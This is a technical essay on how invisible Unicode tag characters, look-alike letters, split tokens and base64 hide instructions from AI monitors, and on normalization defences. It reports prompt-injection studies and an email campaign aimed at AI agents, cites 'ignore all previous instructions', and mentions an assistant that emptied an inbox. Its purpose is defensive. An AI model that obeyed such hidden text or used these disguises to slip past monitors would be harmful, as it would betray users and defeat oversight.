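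Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with an obvious correct answer, and used invisible text in each question to instruct the model to reply with a different word. Graves counted a reply as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The compliance rate therefore leaves out replies with both answers, even though the model had clearly read the hidden text in those cases.

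Each question came in eight versions with hidden text and one without. In two of the eight, the prompt gave the model no hint of the hidden text. In the other six, it said that the invisible characters contained an instruction, and in most of these it also explained how to decode them. Graves ran the full set twice, once with the model alone and once with a tool that let the model write and run small programs. The experiment produced 8,308 graded outputs.

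Without the tool, compliance across all versions with hidden text ranged from 0.1% for the most resistant models to 16.9% for the least resistant. With the tool, every model's rate rose, and the range was 1.6% to 71.2%. The tool raises compliance because a model may find it hard to recognise letters in a string of unusual tokens, but decoding them with code is easy.

The high rates depended on hints in the prompt, however. With neither tools nor hints, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hints, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. Three quarters of the versions with hidden text included hints, so the 71.2% mostly measures what that model did when told where to look. If all versions were about equally common in the data, the model complied in roughly nine out of ten hinted cases.

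Graves relates this to two kinds of attacker. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page or an email can't add hints to the system's prompt, so the low rates apply. One who can also influence the prompt, perhaps by writing the description of a tool the agent uses, might be able to supply the hints. Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of models' ability and the unhinted ones as a measure of how readily models act on hidden text without help.

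This evidence suggests the assistant that emptied its user's inbox would have been unusual among these five models, at least if its prompt didn't mention hidden text. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, so even a 1% success rate may be enough. The instructions in the test were also harmless, so the experiment can't show whether a model that replies with the wrong colour would also delete somebody's email.

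One part of the study tested whether models are less likely to comply when the hidden text bluntly tells them to ignore all previous instructions. Compliance was lower than with the polite wording in two models, higher in two others, and not clearly different in the fifth. The blunt wording always came with full decoding rules and the polite wording often didn't, so the two increases may be due to the rules. The two decreases are more convincing, since those models complied less despite having more help.

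Graves tested models that answer questions, not monitors, but the results suggest a problem for monitors too. Many monitors are language models without tools. If such a monitor is as poor at reading invisible text as the five models were without tools, it may allow an email with a hidden instruction that an agent with a programming tool could decode. This would be a reading mismatch even though both received identical code points. But the agent would have to run a program to decode the text, and a monitor that reviews actions before they run can check that program. Graves recommends treating this kind of decoding as suspicious.

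### An invoice with two readers

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a criminal email campaign that combined ordinary fraud with a hidden instruction. The email security company Sublime Security observed it on October 22, 2026. The emails claimed to come from a North American cybersecurity company and contained invoices for around $88,000. They went mainly to financial controllers, used the names of the target company's founders or chief executives, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The senders also invented earlier messages so that each email looked like part of a conversation.

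All of that was for the human reader. Invisible text in the same email contained instructions for any AI agent that processed the inbox to forward the invoice to the people in the company who pay bills. The request was modest, and agents that sort email may forward messages like this routinely. Forwarding the invoice could also make the fraud harder to catch, because it would then come from the financial controller's account instead of a stranger's.

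Sublime Security tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't say how many models were tested or how often each result occurred, and describes no case in which an agent forwarded an invoice. Still, some of the models evidently read invisible text in a realistic email, which fits Graves's finding that the rate without hints is low but not always zero.

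Sublime Security detected the campaign from a combination of signs, including the tag characters, first-time senders, suspicious requests for money, and the invented conversations. As in Microsoft's case, the other signs were good reasons to stop the emails even if a filter ignored the invisible text.

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* also describes hidden text meant to persuade a monitor, in this case an AI system that screens email, to change its verdict from malicious to benign. Giving a monitor the same text as the model creates this risk, because a monitor that can read a hidden instruction might also follow it. A fixed rule that only checks for tag characters avoids the risk because it doesn't follow instructions.

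### Are rare characters easy to catch?

Some security companies describe invisible text as a way to defeat filters. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, analysed a funding scam much like the ones Microsoft found and concluded that the split keywords "simply did not exist" for filter engines. The email also passed the usual sender authentication checks. IRONSCALES says its own product caught the email where content filters could not.

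Microsoft draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that tag characters are so uncommon in normal email that they strongly suggest manipulation. Using them to make a message look harmless can therefore make it easier to detect. Security Arsenal agrees, and sees essentially no legitimate use for tag characters in email, documents or typed commands. That overlooks the three flags, but a rule can easily allow for them. It should exempt only each flag's exact character sequence and still check the rest of the message.

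IRONSCALES is right about filters that only search for words, and Microsoft is right that anyone who looks for tag characters will find them. Microsoft's argument is stronger for tag characters, because a simple rule that takes little compute can detect them without understanding the message. But the operator needs to have such a rule. Microsoft had one because its researchers happened to be looking for attacks on AI assistants.

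A match is also less conclusive than it may sound. Suppose that a rule matches *A* abusive messages and *B* harmless ones in a day. The proportion of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{A}{A + B}$$

On February 8, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. If nearly all of these were harmless, as Microsoft's description of the background suggests, then *A* and the proportion of correct alarms were both close to zero. On February 9, if *B* was still about 21,000, *A* was about 1.28 million and 98% of the alarms from the same rule were correct. The characters are a high-confidence signal during a large campaign, but on a quiet day most of the alarms may come from security companies forwarding each other's samples.

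An operator's response to a match should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A chatbot can reject a message with stray tag characters and ask the user to type it again, which will bother very few people. An email service that silently deletes messages has more reason to be careful. GitHub (2025), the website where programmers share code, only displays a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text, and advises the reader to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that they are necessary. A warning works when a programmer is about to read the file anyway, but it wouldn't work for 21,000 emails a day, or for an AI agent that reads the file without looking at the warning.

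Software could also stop hiding the characters. A commenter on *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued that it would be safer for browsers and other programs to display tag characters as gibberish. People would then notice hidden instructions. The drawback seems small: devices that don't support the flag of Wales would show some gibberish after the black flag.

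These methods work less well for joiners, non-joiners and other invisible characters that people use every day. Microsoft lists several of them among the characters that spammers have long used to split words, but a rule that flagged them all would also flag much Persian text and many emoji. Graves recommends that filters look for the particular patterns that hidden messages produce instead of whole categories of characters. Context can also help, because a non-joiner that is normal inside a Persian verb has no purpose between two letters of an English word.

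## Look-alike letters, split words and encoded text

A sender can disguise a message while keeping every character visible, by swapping letters for others that look the same, misspelling a word, or writing the whole message in a notation such as base64. A monitor may still miss the meaning.

### Look-alike characters

The Latin letter o (U+006F) and the Cyrillic letter о (U+043E) look identical in most fonts. Characters that resemble each other but have different code points are called look-alike characters.

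If someone types "scope" with a Cyrillic о, any English speaker can still read it, but a filter that searches for "scope" compares code points and finds no match. Converting the text to Unicode's standard form won't help, because Unicode treats look-alikes as distinct characters, as *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, points out.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a method for finding look-alikes. Software replaces each character with a standard representative of all the characters that resemble it. The result is the text's "skeleton", and two pieces of text *X* and *Y* are look-alikes if

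$$\operatorname{skeleton}(X) = \operatorname{skeleton}(Y)$$

Both versions of "scope" have the same skeleton, so a filter that compares skeletons will catch either one. The list behind this method covers 6,565 characters, according to the blogger paultendo in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

A filter can also look for words that mix scripts, since few English words contain a Cyrillic letter. This catches "scope" with one letter swapped for a Cyrillic look-alike. But all five letters have look-alikes, so the filter misses a version written entirely in Cyrillic.

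### What happens to the tokens

Trained classifiers don't search for exact words, but look-alikes can mislead them the same way as the invisible characters that spammers put inside "funding". If the "о" in "scope" is Cyrillic, the classifier may receive "sc", the Cyrillic letter and "pe" instead of one familiar token. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that look-alikes weakened a detector of AI-written text, and offers the same explanation.

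Typos made with ordinary letters can have the same effect, because they also break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) showed that small spelling changes made some classifiers miss harmful text that its recipient could still understand, while classifiers that split words differently were unaffected.

A large language model often recovers the meaning anyway, because it has learned from far more text, including plenty of bad spelling, and can use the rest of the sentence. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the splitting itself by giving three models unchanged text in unusual pieces, such as "c" and "at" for "cat". Across 20 benchmarks, the most robust model kept 93.4% of its normal performance and the least robust kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8% and 62.0%. The models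 that did better on ordinary text also did better with odd splits, and they seemed to process the splits as misspellings.

These models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so today's leading models probably do even better. The experiment doesn't directly cover look-alike letters, which change the text itself as well as how it splits.

The result also does not carry over fully to other languages. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages and found average losses of 9.9% to 23.7%, depending on the model. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces. A monitor built on a language model may therefore be easier to confuse in those languages. Further training on varied splits reduced the problem, even when the training text was all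 English.

Disguised text is dangerous when the model can read it but the monitor can't. If neither can read it, the request gets past the monitor but the model can't carry it out. Operators who protect a large model with a small classifier are therefore more vulnerable to these attacks than those whose monitor reads about as well as the model.

### Replacing the look-alikes

An operator can replace look-alikes with ordinary letters before the classifier receives the text. In *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, look-alikes changed 5.5% of the classifier's decisions, and replacing them reduced this to zero. The same researchers produced the look-alike text and wrote the program that restored it. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

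Replacing too many look-alike characters causes new errors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two lists of look-alikes on nine detectors of AI-written text. A short, hand-picked list replaced 61.8% of the substituted characters and caused no additional false positives. Unicode's full list replaced 98.0%, but it didn't restore detection, and it made four of the nine detectors mislabel more human writing as AI-written.

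The likely reason is that the full list also changes normal text. It replaces the digit 1 with a lowercase l, so "Apollo 11" becomes "Apollo ll". The Unicode Consortium designed skeletons only for comparing two strings and warns developers not to use them to clean text.

Even a short list of look-alike letters to replace can corrupt a legitimate name. All four letters of the Russian name Вера (Vera) resemble Latin letters, and a program that replaced them would produce "Bepa". A rule against mixed scripts would not flag Вера, but it would flag the brand name Toys-Я-Us, which contains a Cyrillic letter. Searching for every word that has a look-alike in another script is worse. The Unicode Consortium says this is "likely to flag a large number of legitimate strings" in Latin and Cyrillic.

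It recommends looking at the context. The Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is normal in a Cyrillic web address but suspicious in front of ".com". Similarly, a monitor could ignore Cyrillic words in a Russian sentence and examine those in an English one. An English message might still include the name Вера to ask how it's pronounced, so the monitor shouldn't block a message just because it contains a look-alike. It can check both the original text and a copy with the look-alikes replaced, and block the message only if one of them is harmful. The name becomes "Bepa" in the copy, but that alone doesn't get the message blocked.

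Cleaning can also cause problems during training. *DeBERTa-ConPara* first cleaned both its detector's training data and the text the detector checked, but found that cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples the detector could have learned from. The later version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it checks.

### Training on disguised text

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) relied on training alone in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. They trained a small guard model for Russian and English on requests with altered spelling, symbols and capitals. They altered both harmless and harmful requests so the guard wouldn't learn to treat strange spelling itself as a sign of harm.

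They tested the guard on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests, each in its original form and in eight altered versions. It missed 4.1% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.3% of the harmless ones in their original form. For the altered versions, those rates rose to 12.3% and 13.9%. The team had used these requests during development, so the true error rates may be higher.

Some of the alterations are ordinary mistakes, and many of the people such a guard stops will not have disguised anything on purpose. A Russian speaker who forgets to switch keyboards will type "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"), and the guard flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in this form. It also flagged 17.3% of harmless requests in capitals and 12.7% of those with some characters replaced, which look roughly like careless typing.

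The training also seems to have taught the guard to recognize particular disguises rather than disguised text in general. An earlier version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. A few letters in its training data were converted differently from those in the test data. After the team corrected this and rebalanced the training data, the guard missed 12.5%.

That is a large improvement, but the team couldn't reduce both kinds of error at the same time. Over six rounds of added training data, whenever the guard caught more of the disguised harmful requests, it tended to flag more of the harmless ones, and when it caught fewer, it tended to flag fewer. The guard has only 0.6 billion parameters, and Oblakov and colleagues don't know whether a larger model would avoid the trade-off.

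### "Token smuggling"

People often call these disguises "token smuggling", but the name has had at least three meanings. The first dates from March 2023, when Pirate Wires' *gpt4 token smuggling* used it for a trick that split up words so that OpenAI's GPT-4 didn't put the pieces together until it had begun to answer.

The meaning then broadened. Learn Prompting, an online guide by Schulhoff, applies the name to giving a model part of a word and letting it work out the rest, and discusses this alongside base64. The guide is undated, but it refers to the original trick, so it came later. A third meaning had appeared by April 2025. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, by Hackett, Birch and colleagues, uses "smuggling" for text hidden in emoji or tag characters, and reports that disguised prompts could get past each of the six detectors tested.

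In each of these techniques, a filter misses wording that the model still understands. Most people now use the term in this sense, which is too loose to help an engineer decide what to fix. A simple rule can find tag characters, but to catch a word that the model assembles from pieces, the monitor has to check what the model writes.

### Encoded text and the gap in ability

Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an image, in 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, + and /. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so the word "amazon" becomes "YW1hem9u". Programmers use it to put data into formats that can hold only text. They call it an encoding, although it works in the opposite direction from UTF-8, which turns characters into bytes. Base64 has no secret key, so anyone who recognises it can reverse it.

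Many language models can decode base64 without help because their training data contained a lot of it, but a small classifier used as a monitor usually can't. Like the monitor that couldn't interpret Luganda, it receives the same characters as the model but lacks the ability to interpret them.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier 100 harmful prompts encoded in base64, and it caught 7% of them. When a small program decoded the prompts first, the same classifier caught all of them, so the encoding had caused the earlier misses.

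All 100 prompts were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms decoding would cause. Ahmed and colleagues' rule for recognising base64 matches any four valid characters in a row, including the word "time". That word decodes to three bytes that aren't valid UTF-8. A monitor could discard most such accidental matches by keeping only results that are readable text.

The same check handles much of the base64 in program code. Suppose a programmer pastes a web page's code into a chatbot and asks why the logo is in the wrong place. The code may contain the whole logo as thousands of characters of base64. These decode to an image, so a text monitor can ignore them. Other code contains base64 that decodes to text, such as a sample email for testing a program. The monitor should evaluate that text like any other text, instead of treating the base64 as evidence of an attack.

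Monitors of a model's internal activity come closer to matching the model's own ability to decode text. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), such monitors could detect encoded harmful text only when the model had learned to decode it. This is nearly ideal for a defender, since text the model can't decode is unlikely to do harm through that model.

### Amazon's three layers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends against trying to decode all input. *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that a sender can nest one encoding inside another or mix encoded passages with plain text. Decoding every variation as messages arrive would take a lot of computing power and cause false alarms on product codes, technical documents and program code. AWS describes three layers of protection instead.

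The first lets encoded input through to the model and checks the reply, which may be in plain English even when the request wasn't.

The second covers replies that aren't in plain English. In AWS's example, a user writes "amazon" in base64 and asks for that company's stock symbol, also in base64. A rule against discussing Amazon's stock might miss both the question and the answer. AWS therefore filters prompts to block requests for encoded replies.

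The third layer is optional and blocks all encoded text in both prompts and replies. AWS suggests it for organisations that can't accept the risk of letting any through.

Checking the reply makes sense for a chatbot, because the harm is usually in what the model writes to the user. For an agent, the operator also has to check tool calls. AWS gives reasons for using the three layers but publishes no detection rates for them.

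A monitor that checks only the reply can also miss harmful content when the prompt has given ordinary words a special meaning, because the reply can look innocent on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate checks on prompts and replies with a classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. People whom Anthropic had asked to attack the system found 2 serious weaknesses in about 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

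The final version is more convincing. It adds a monitor of the model's internal activity, which checks all traffic using little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a combination of that monitor and a separate classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The new system also flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the older one had refused 0.38%, which shows that a stronger monitor doesn't have to stop more innocent users. The testers used many kinds of attack, so the results don't show how much of the improvement applies to encoded text.

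### Should an operator block all encoded text?

The main argument for AWS's third layer is that a monitor can often recognise encoded text it cannot decode, so it can block a message without interpreting it. Blocking would also cause little inconvenience on some services, such as a bank's chatbot, where hardly any customers need base64 and those who use it can ask again in plain text.

Programmers would be affected much more, since they routinely paste in files that contain base64. AWS's sample rule makes an exception for code snippets, web addresses and text that only discusses encoding. These exceptions are sensible, but they leave the other two layers to catch any encoded text inside program code.

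It is also hard to say what counts as encoded. Base64 clearly does, but so might "ghbdtn", which is the Russian word for "hello" typed by mistake on an English keyboard layout. A monitor may have just as much trouble reading an unfamiliar language. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for AI agents that make payments. It recognised instructions in look-alike letters but needed a separate decoding step for base64. On 50 harmless samples, its false alarms came mainly from Hebrew shop policies, program code and step-by-step tutorials. An operator who blocked everything the monitor had trouble reading would turn away many people because of the language they wrote in.

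So a blanket block is reasonable for a service with a narrow purpose, but a poor choice for a coding assistant or a service with users who write in many languages. Those services would do better to decode the common notations and check the original text, the decoded text, and the model's replies and actions. The monitor will still be unable to read some text. The model can help a user identify the type of file that text came from, but an agent shouldn't make a payment based on it without a person's approval.

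## Putting text into one standard form before checking it

Accents that software stores in two ways, escape codes, tag characters and look-alike letters all cause trouble for the same reason: many different sequences of code points can represent the same words. The main defence is to convert every message to one agreed version before the monitor checks it. This takes five steps:

1. A parser unpacks the request and turns its bytes and escape codes into characters. It follows the rules of each format strictly and doesn't guess what a damaged message was supposed to contain.
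2. The program converts the characters to one of Unicode's standard forms, so that the two spellings of é become the same.
3. It removes or flags characters that have no place in the message, such as tag characters outside a flag emoji.
4. The monitor checks the result.
5. If the monitor allows the message, the application sends that same result to the model.

An email might contain the word "café" with its accent stored as a separate character, a Welsh flag, and an instruction, written in tag characters, to delete the inbox. After the third step, the accent is part of the letter, the flag is intact and the instruction is gone. The monitor and the model both receive this cleaned version.

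The last step is easy to leave out because the monitor seems to work without it. But if an application cleans the monitor's copy and sends the original to the model, the two read different text, which is the same mismatch that led to the emptied inbox in the earlier example. Microsoft sums up its advice as "normalize before you match", and tells operators to clean email the same way before an AI assistant reads it.

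### Why the order matters

Programmers often check input before converting it to a standard form, so the check misses anything that becomes dangerous only after conversion. MITRE's public list of software weaknesses includes this mistake as *CWE-180*.

MITRE's example is a program that should open files from only one folder. It checks that the requested path starts with that folder's name, and then converts the path to its standard form. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can start with the permitted folder's name and still point to a file outside it. The solution is to convert the path first and then check the result.

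The same thing happens with text. In *Unicode Security Considerations*, the Unicode Consortium imagines a gatekeeper that blocks the word "delete" but lets "DELETE" through to a later program that converts capitals to lowercase. The word can also get through in circled letters if a later program converts those to plain ones. The Consortium hasn't maintained this document since 2014, and its notice *Stabilized Technical Report* warns that some of the recommendations may conflict with newer standards. The advice to convert text before checking it still holds, and MITRE gives the same advice in its current entry.

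For an AI monitor, the later program may be the model's own tokenizer, since some tokenizers also convert text. If the monitor searches the text as it arrived, the tokenizer can turn circled letters into a plain forbidden word after the check. An operator therefore needs to find out what the tokenizer converts and apply at least those conversions before the monitor reads the text.

Removing characters after the check causes the same problem, and MITRE lists this as a separate weakness. A message could contain the forbidden word "delete" with an extra character in the middle. The gatekeeper doesn't detect the word, which reappears when a later program removes the extra character.

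MITRE also warns against decoding input twice. A programmer might ask a chatbot what an escape code means. One round of decoding gives the chatbot the code as the programmer typed it, but a second round turns it into the character it represents, and the question no longer makes sense. If the second round comes after the check, it can also produce text that the monitor never checked. A monitor that decodes base64 should therefore work on a separate copy and leave the text sent to the model unchanged.

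Joining pieces of text can undo the conversion. If one piece ends in "cafe" and the next starts with a separate accent, each piece is in standard form but the combined text isn't. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that this can happen with every standard form it defines. So the application should convert the prompt after assembling it from the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents. Converted text can be cut safely, because any part of it is still in standard form.

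Conversion can also change the length of a text. The Arabic character U+FDFA, a blessing that Muslims write after the name of the Prophet Muhammad, becomes 18 characters in one of the forms. A monitor and a model service that both limit text length should therefore apply their limits at the same stage.

### What the standard forms merge

Unicode has four standard forms. NFC and NFKC combine letters and accents where possible. The other two keep them apart and are mostly useful for processing inside a program.

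NFC merges only sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same. NFKC, where the K stands for "compatibility", also merges characters that look different but have a related meaning, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5.

| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e followed by a separate accent | é | é |
| The ohm sign | The Greek letter Ω | The Greek letter Ω |
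| The single character ﬁ | ﬁ | fi |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| 1¼ | 1¼ | 11⁄4 |
| "scope" with a Cyrillic о | No change | No change |
| Tag characters | No change | No change |
| A zero-width non-joiner | No change | No change |

NFKC catches more disguises than NFC, but it can also change what a text means. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and 1¼ cups of flour into 11⁄4 cups. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its Q&A page on normalization recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, which are names that a system uses to tell things apart, such as user names.

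A monitor can check both the NFC version of a text and an NFKC copy, in which circled letters and similar variants are plain. The application sends the NFC version to the model, so the model still gets the correct sum.

Neither form removes tag characters or merges Latin and Cyrillic look-alikes, because normalization only merges different ways of writing what Unicode defines as the same character. The Cyrillic о is a separate letter with the same shape as the Latin o. A tag character corresponds to an ordinary letter, but Unicode doesn't define it as a version of that letter.

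The Unicode Consortium's procedure for comparing look-alikes first normalizes the text, then removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its standard look-alike, and normalizes the text again. An operator who only calls a normalization function completes just the first step.

The look-alike list can also conflict with NFKC, as the developer paultendo reports in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The list groups characters by appearance, while NFKC groups them by meaning. For example, the list treats the long s of old printed books, ſ, as an f because it looks like one, but NFKC turns it into an s. A program that uses both methods can get a different word depending on which it applies first.

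An operator might instead allow only characters from an approved list. In *RFC 9839*, Bray and Hoffman define three such lists for data formats, each stricter than the last. The strictest leaves out obsolete control codes, code points Unicode reserves as "noncharacters", and the code points UTF-16 uses in pairs. But it still includes the tag characters, the joiners and the whole Cyrillic alphabet. Bray and Hoffman wanted to exclude only code points that can never represent useful text, which they call "a low bar". The list is a good starting point for the third step, but an operator still needs a separate rule for tag characters.

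*Unicode Security Mechanisms*, which contains the look-alike procedure, isn't a complete solution either. It covers identifiers, not general text, and says that collecting data on strings that could slip past a gatekeeper is not currently a goal. Operators can draw on its rules for chat messages, but they have to adapt and test them.

### Cleaning until nothing changes

A filter that deletes "ab" turns "aabb" into "ab", because removing the inner "ab" joins the outer letters into a new one.

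If *c*(*x*) is the result of cleaning the text *x* once, a safe cleaning step has the property

$$c(c(x)) = c(x) \quad \text{for every text } x$$

Mathematicians call such a function idempotent, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing. The filter above is not idempotent, because cleaning "aabb" once gives "ab" and cleaning it twice gives an empty string.

The usual solution is to repeat the cleaning until a pass makes no change. If the filter only deletes, this always ends, because every pass that changes the text also shortens it. But a text with 5,000 a's followed by 5,000 b's needs 5,000 passes to clear, so someone could send one to slow the monitor down. A limit of a few passes prevents this. The monitor can reject any message that is still changing at the limit, which ordinary messages will rarely come close to reaching.

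MITRE's *CWE-182* covers filters that collapse data into something unsafe. One of its real cases is a web filter that deleted script tags but failed when one tag was nested inside another.

A filter for single characters can have this problem too, although deleting every x from a text never produces a new x. AWS found it in a commonly proposed Java filter for removing tag characters.

This happens because Java uses UTF-16, which stores each tag character as two units that have no meaning on their own. The filter goes through the text once and deletes every complete tag character. If a deleted character stood between two stray halves, the deletion joins them into a new tag character, as in the "aabb" example.

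AWS's corrected version also deletes stray halves, and it repeats until nothing changes. Deleting them leaves nothing to join, so the repetition mainly confirms that the first pass worked. Python stores whole code points, so halves don't combine and one pass is enough. AWS still deletes stray halves in Python because many models can piece them together.

The corrected Java filter has a less serious fault that AWS doesn't mention. To recognise a stray half, the published code checks only the last 16 bits of each code point. It therefore also deletes about 2,000 rare Chinese characters and the symbols of a script for writing sign languages, because their last 16 bits match those of a stray half. Tests that use only attacks would never reveal this, so an operator also has to run the filter on text that it should leave unchanged.

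Even Unicode's own procedures have had this kind of problem. In versions 3.0 to 4.0.1, programs had to normalize some unusual texts twice before the texts stopped changing, and the look-alike procedure wasn't always idempotent before version 7.0. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* refers readers to a 2013 article by the music service Spotify about a similar error in its handling of user names, which led to a security breach.

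Steps that are each idempotent can also fail when combined. For example, NFC can't join an e and its separate accent if an invisible character stands between them. When the next step removes that character, the e and the accent are still separate, so a filter looking for "café" with a single é will miss the word. Running NFC again joins them, so the program should repeat the whole sequence of conversion and removal until nothing changes.

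### Four ways to respond

When a program finds a suspicious character, it can repair the text, reject the message, or flag it and let it through. It can also convert the message to an image and read the text from that.

Repairing the text is the most convenient option for the user, who may never notice. But a repair can either delete the bad part or replace it with a visible placeholder, and experts seem to disagree about which to do. Microsoft recommends stripping invisible characters. Bray and Hoffman call silently deleting a malformed part of a text "a known security risk", and recommend either rejecting the text or replacing the bad part with a placeholder, usually �. The Unicode Consortium explains that deletion can be "quite nasty" because it joins characters that were separate.

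Deleting characters and replacing them with a placeholder are each right in different cases. When spammers split "funding" with an invisible character, deleting that character restores the word for the monitor, while a placeholder would leave it split. Deletion is safe here if it happens before the check and the model receives the same cleaned text. A placeholder is safer for damaged data, where nobody knows what the missing part was, and for any removal that has to happen after the check.

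Repair can also damage legitimate text. AWS's filter turns the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. AWS considers this a minor limitation that won't affect most business uses, which seems fair for tag characters. A filter that also removes joiners and non-joiners does more damage. It splits the female astronaut emoji into a woman and a rocket, and it can change what a word means. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, the word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner.

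Sometimes the suspicious character is what the user wants to know about. A programmer whose code won't run because of an invisible character may paste the code into a chatbot and ask what is wrong. If the application removes that character before passing the text to the chatbot, the chatbot won't find the problem.

Rejecting text keeps it from the model without changing anyone's words. The sender learns that there is a problem and can try again. AWS offers rejection as an alternative to cleaning, through a setting that blocks prompts and replies containing tag characters. It advises operators to test the setting on their normal traffic first, because it might also block harmless messages. Rejection causes the most trouble when the sender can't easily try again. A chatbot user can retype a question, but if an assistant refuses to read an email, its user doesn't get the email and the person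 who wrote it may never know.

Flagging the text leaves it intact and records that it looked suspicious. This is the best choice for the programmer with the broken code, and it preserves evidence that a repair would destroy. Microsoft recommends both removing tag characters before matching words and treating their presence as a strong warning sign. The program has to record the warning before it removes the characters, because it can't detect them afterward. A flag doesn't stop an agent from acting by itself, so it should at least trigger a request for approval before any action.

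Like Microsoft's email filter, a monitor can render a message as an image and read it with text recognition. This doesn't require a list of bad characters, handles split words and most look-alikes at once, and doesn't damage Persian text or emoji. However, it takes far more computation than comparing code points, and text recognition makes mistakes. Hidden instructions also don't appear in the image, and the model still receives the original text, so this method can only supplement a check of the data.

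The recent tests of look-alike replacement and picture reading used different tasks and different disguises, so they can't show which response is best. The results for *Baszta* and for Unicode's full look-alike list suggest that a repair works well when it is narrow and the designer knows which characters to expect. Microsoft's 99% comes from real attacks, but the company doesn't say how much of it was due to reading pictures.

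### Do strict rules fall hardest on some languages?

The case for rejecting malformed input instead of repairing it is that a repair is a guess about what the sender meant. A repair can also create dangerous text that wasn't there before, as the Java filter did. Rejecting input leaves less to get wrong, because the program doesn't have to produce new text. MITRE recommends defining acceptable input instead of listing everything bad, and then rejecting input that doesn't fit the definition or transforming it until it does.

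The main objection is that somebody has to write that definition, and it will probably suit English best. The four standard forms leave ASCII text unchanged, and ASCII text contains no joiners, so an engineer who tests a strict rule on plain English will find no problems. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* says that a blanket exclusion of joiners makes it impossible to write common words correctly in some languages. That statement is about identifiers, but in a chat service the same exclusion would affect whole messages.

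An average can hide this harm. If *p*ₗ is the share of harmless messages in language *l*, and *f*ₗ is the share of those that a rule wrongly rejects, the overall false alarm rate is

$$F = \sum_{l} p_l f_l$$

Imagine a service where 1% of harmless messages are in Persian. If a ban on non-joiners rejects 60% of those messages and none in other languages, *F* is only 0.6%, which may look acceptable even though the service has become nearly useless to its Persian users. Operators should therefore measure false alarms separately for each language.

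The objection is a strong argument against banning joiners, but it doesn't favour repair over rejection. A filter that silently deletes non-joiners harms the same people, and they may not find out why the chatbot misunderstood them. If the filter rejects the message, users at least learn that something went wrong. Which characters the filter targets matters more here than whether it deletes them or rejects the message.

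The Unicode Consortium's rules allow joiners and non-joiners only where a language needs them. A non-joiner may appear between two letters that would otherwise connect, and both characters may appear in certain consonant clusters of Indian scripts. These characters are rare enough in practice that the extra checks take little time. The Consortium wrote the rules for identifiers, so a monitor for chat messages would have to add an exception for emoji.

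Such rules still allow joiners that a script does not need. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, but the general rules allow it in many others, where it usually makes no visible difference. The Consortium suggests stricter rules for such scripts, but writing them requires somebody who knows the script. Version 18 of the standard, from August 2026, narrowed the general rules, so an operator who copied them from an older version now allows more than the Consortium recommends.

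A reasonable policy is to reject only what has no legitimate use in the service. For most chat services, that includes the code points that Bray and Hoffman exclude and tag characters outside the three flags. Joiners in their normal places should reach the model unchanged. When a joiner appears elsewhere, such as inside an English word, the monitor can make a copy of the message without it, check both versions, and flag the message without blocking it for that reason alone.

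Strict rejection makes more sense for the values in a tool call. If an agent is about to send money or an email, the recipient's address is an identifier, and *Unicode Security Mechanisms* was written for identifiers. Its rules for email addresses require the part before the @ to be in NFKC and restrict which characters and scripts it may contain. An address that breaks these rules might belong to a real person with an unusual name, so the user should be able to approve it. The agent shouldn't correct the address on its own, because the corrected version may belong to somebody else.

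## Malformed input and monitors that return no verdict

Suppose a customer uploads an old French menu to a chatbot and asks for a translation. The file uses an encoding from before UTF-8, in which é is a single byte that isn't valid UTF-8 on its own. The monitor's program stops with an error when it reaches the é in "café". The model service replaces the byte with a placeholder, and the model, which can easily infer the word, translates the menu.

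The monitor returned no verdict on this message. The menu is harmless, but a harmful file could contain the same kind of byte. What happens to that file depends on how the application handles a missing verdict.

### Malformed or just unusual

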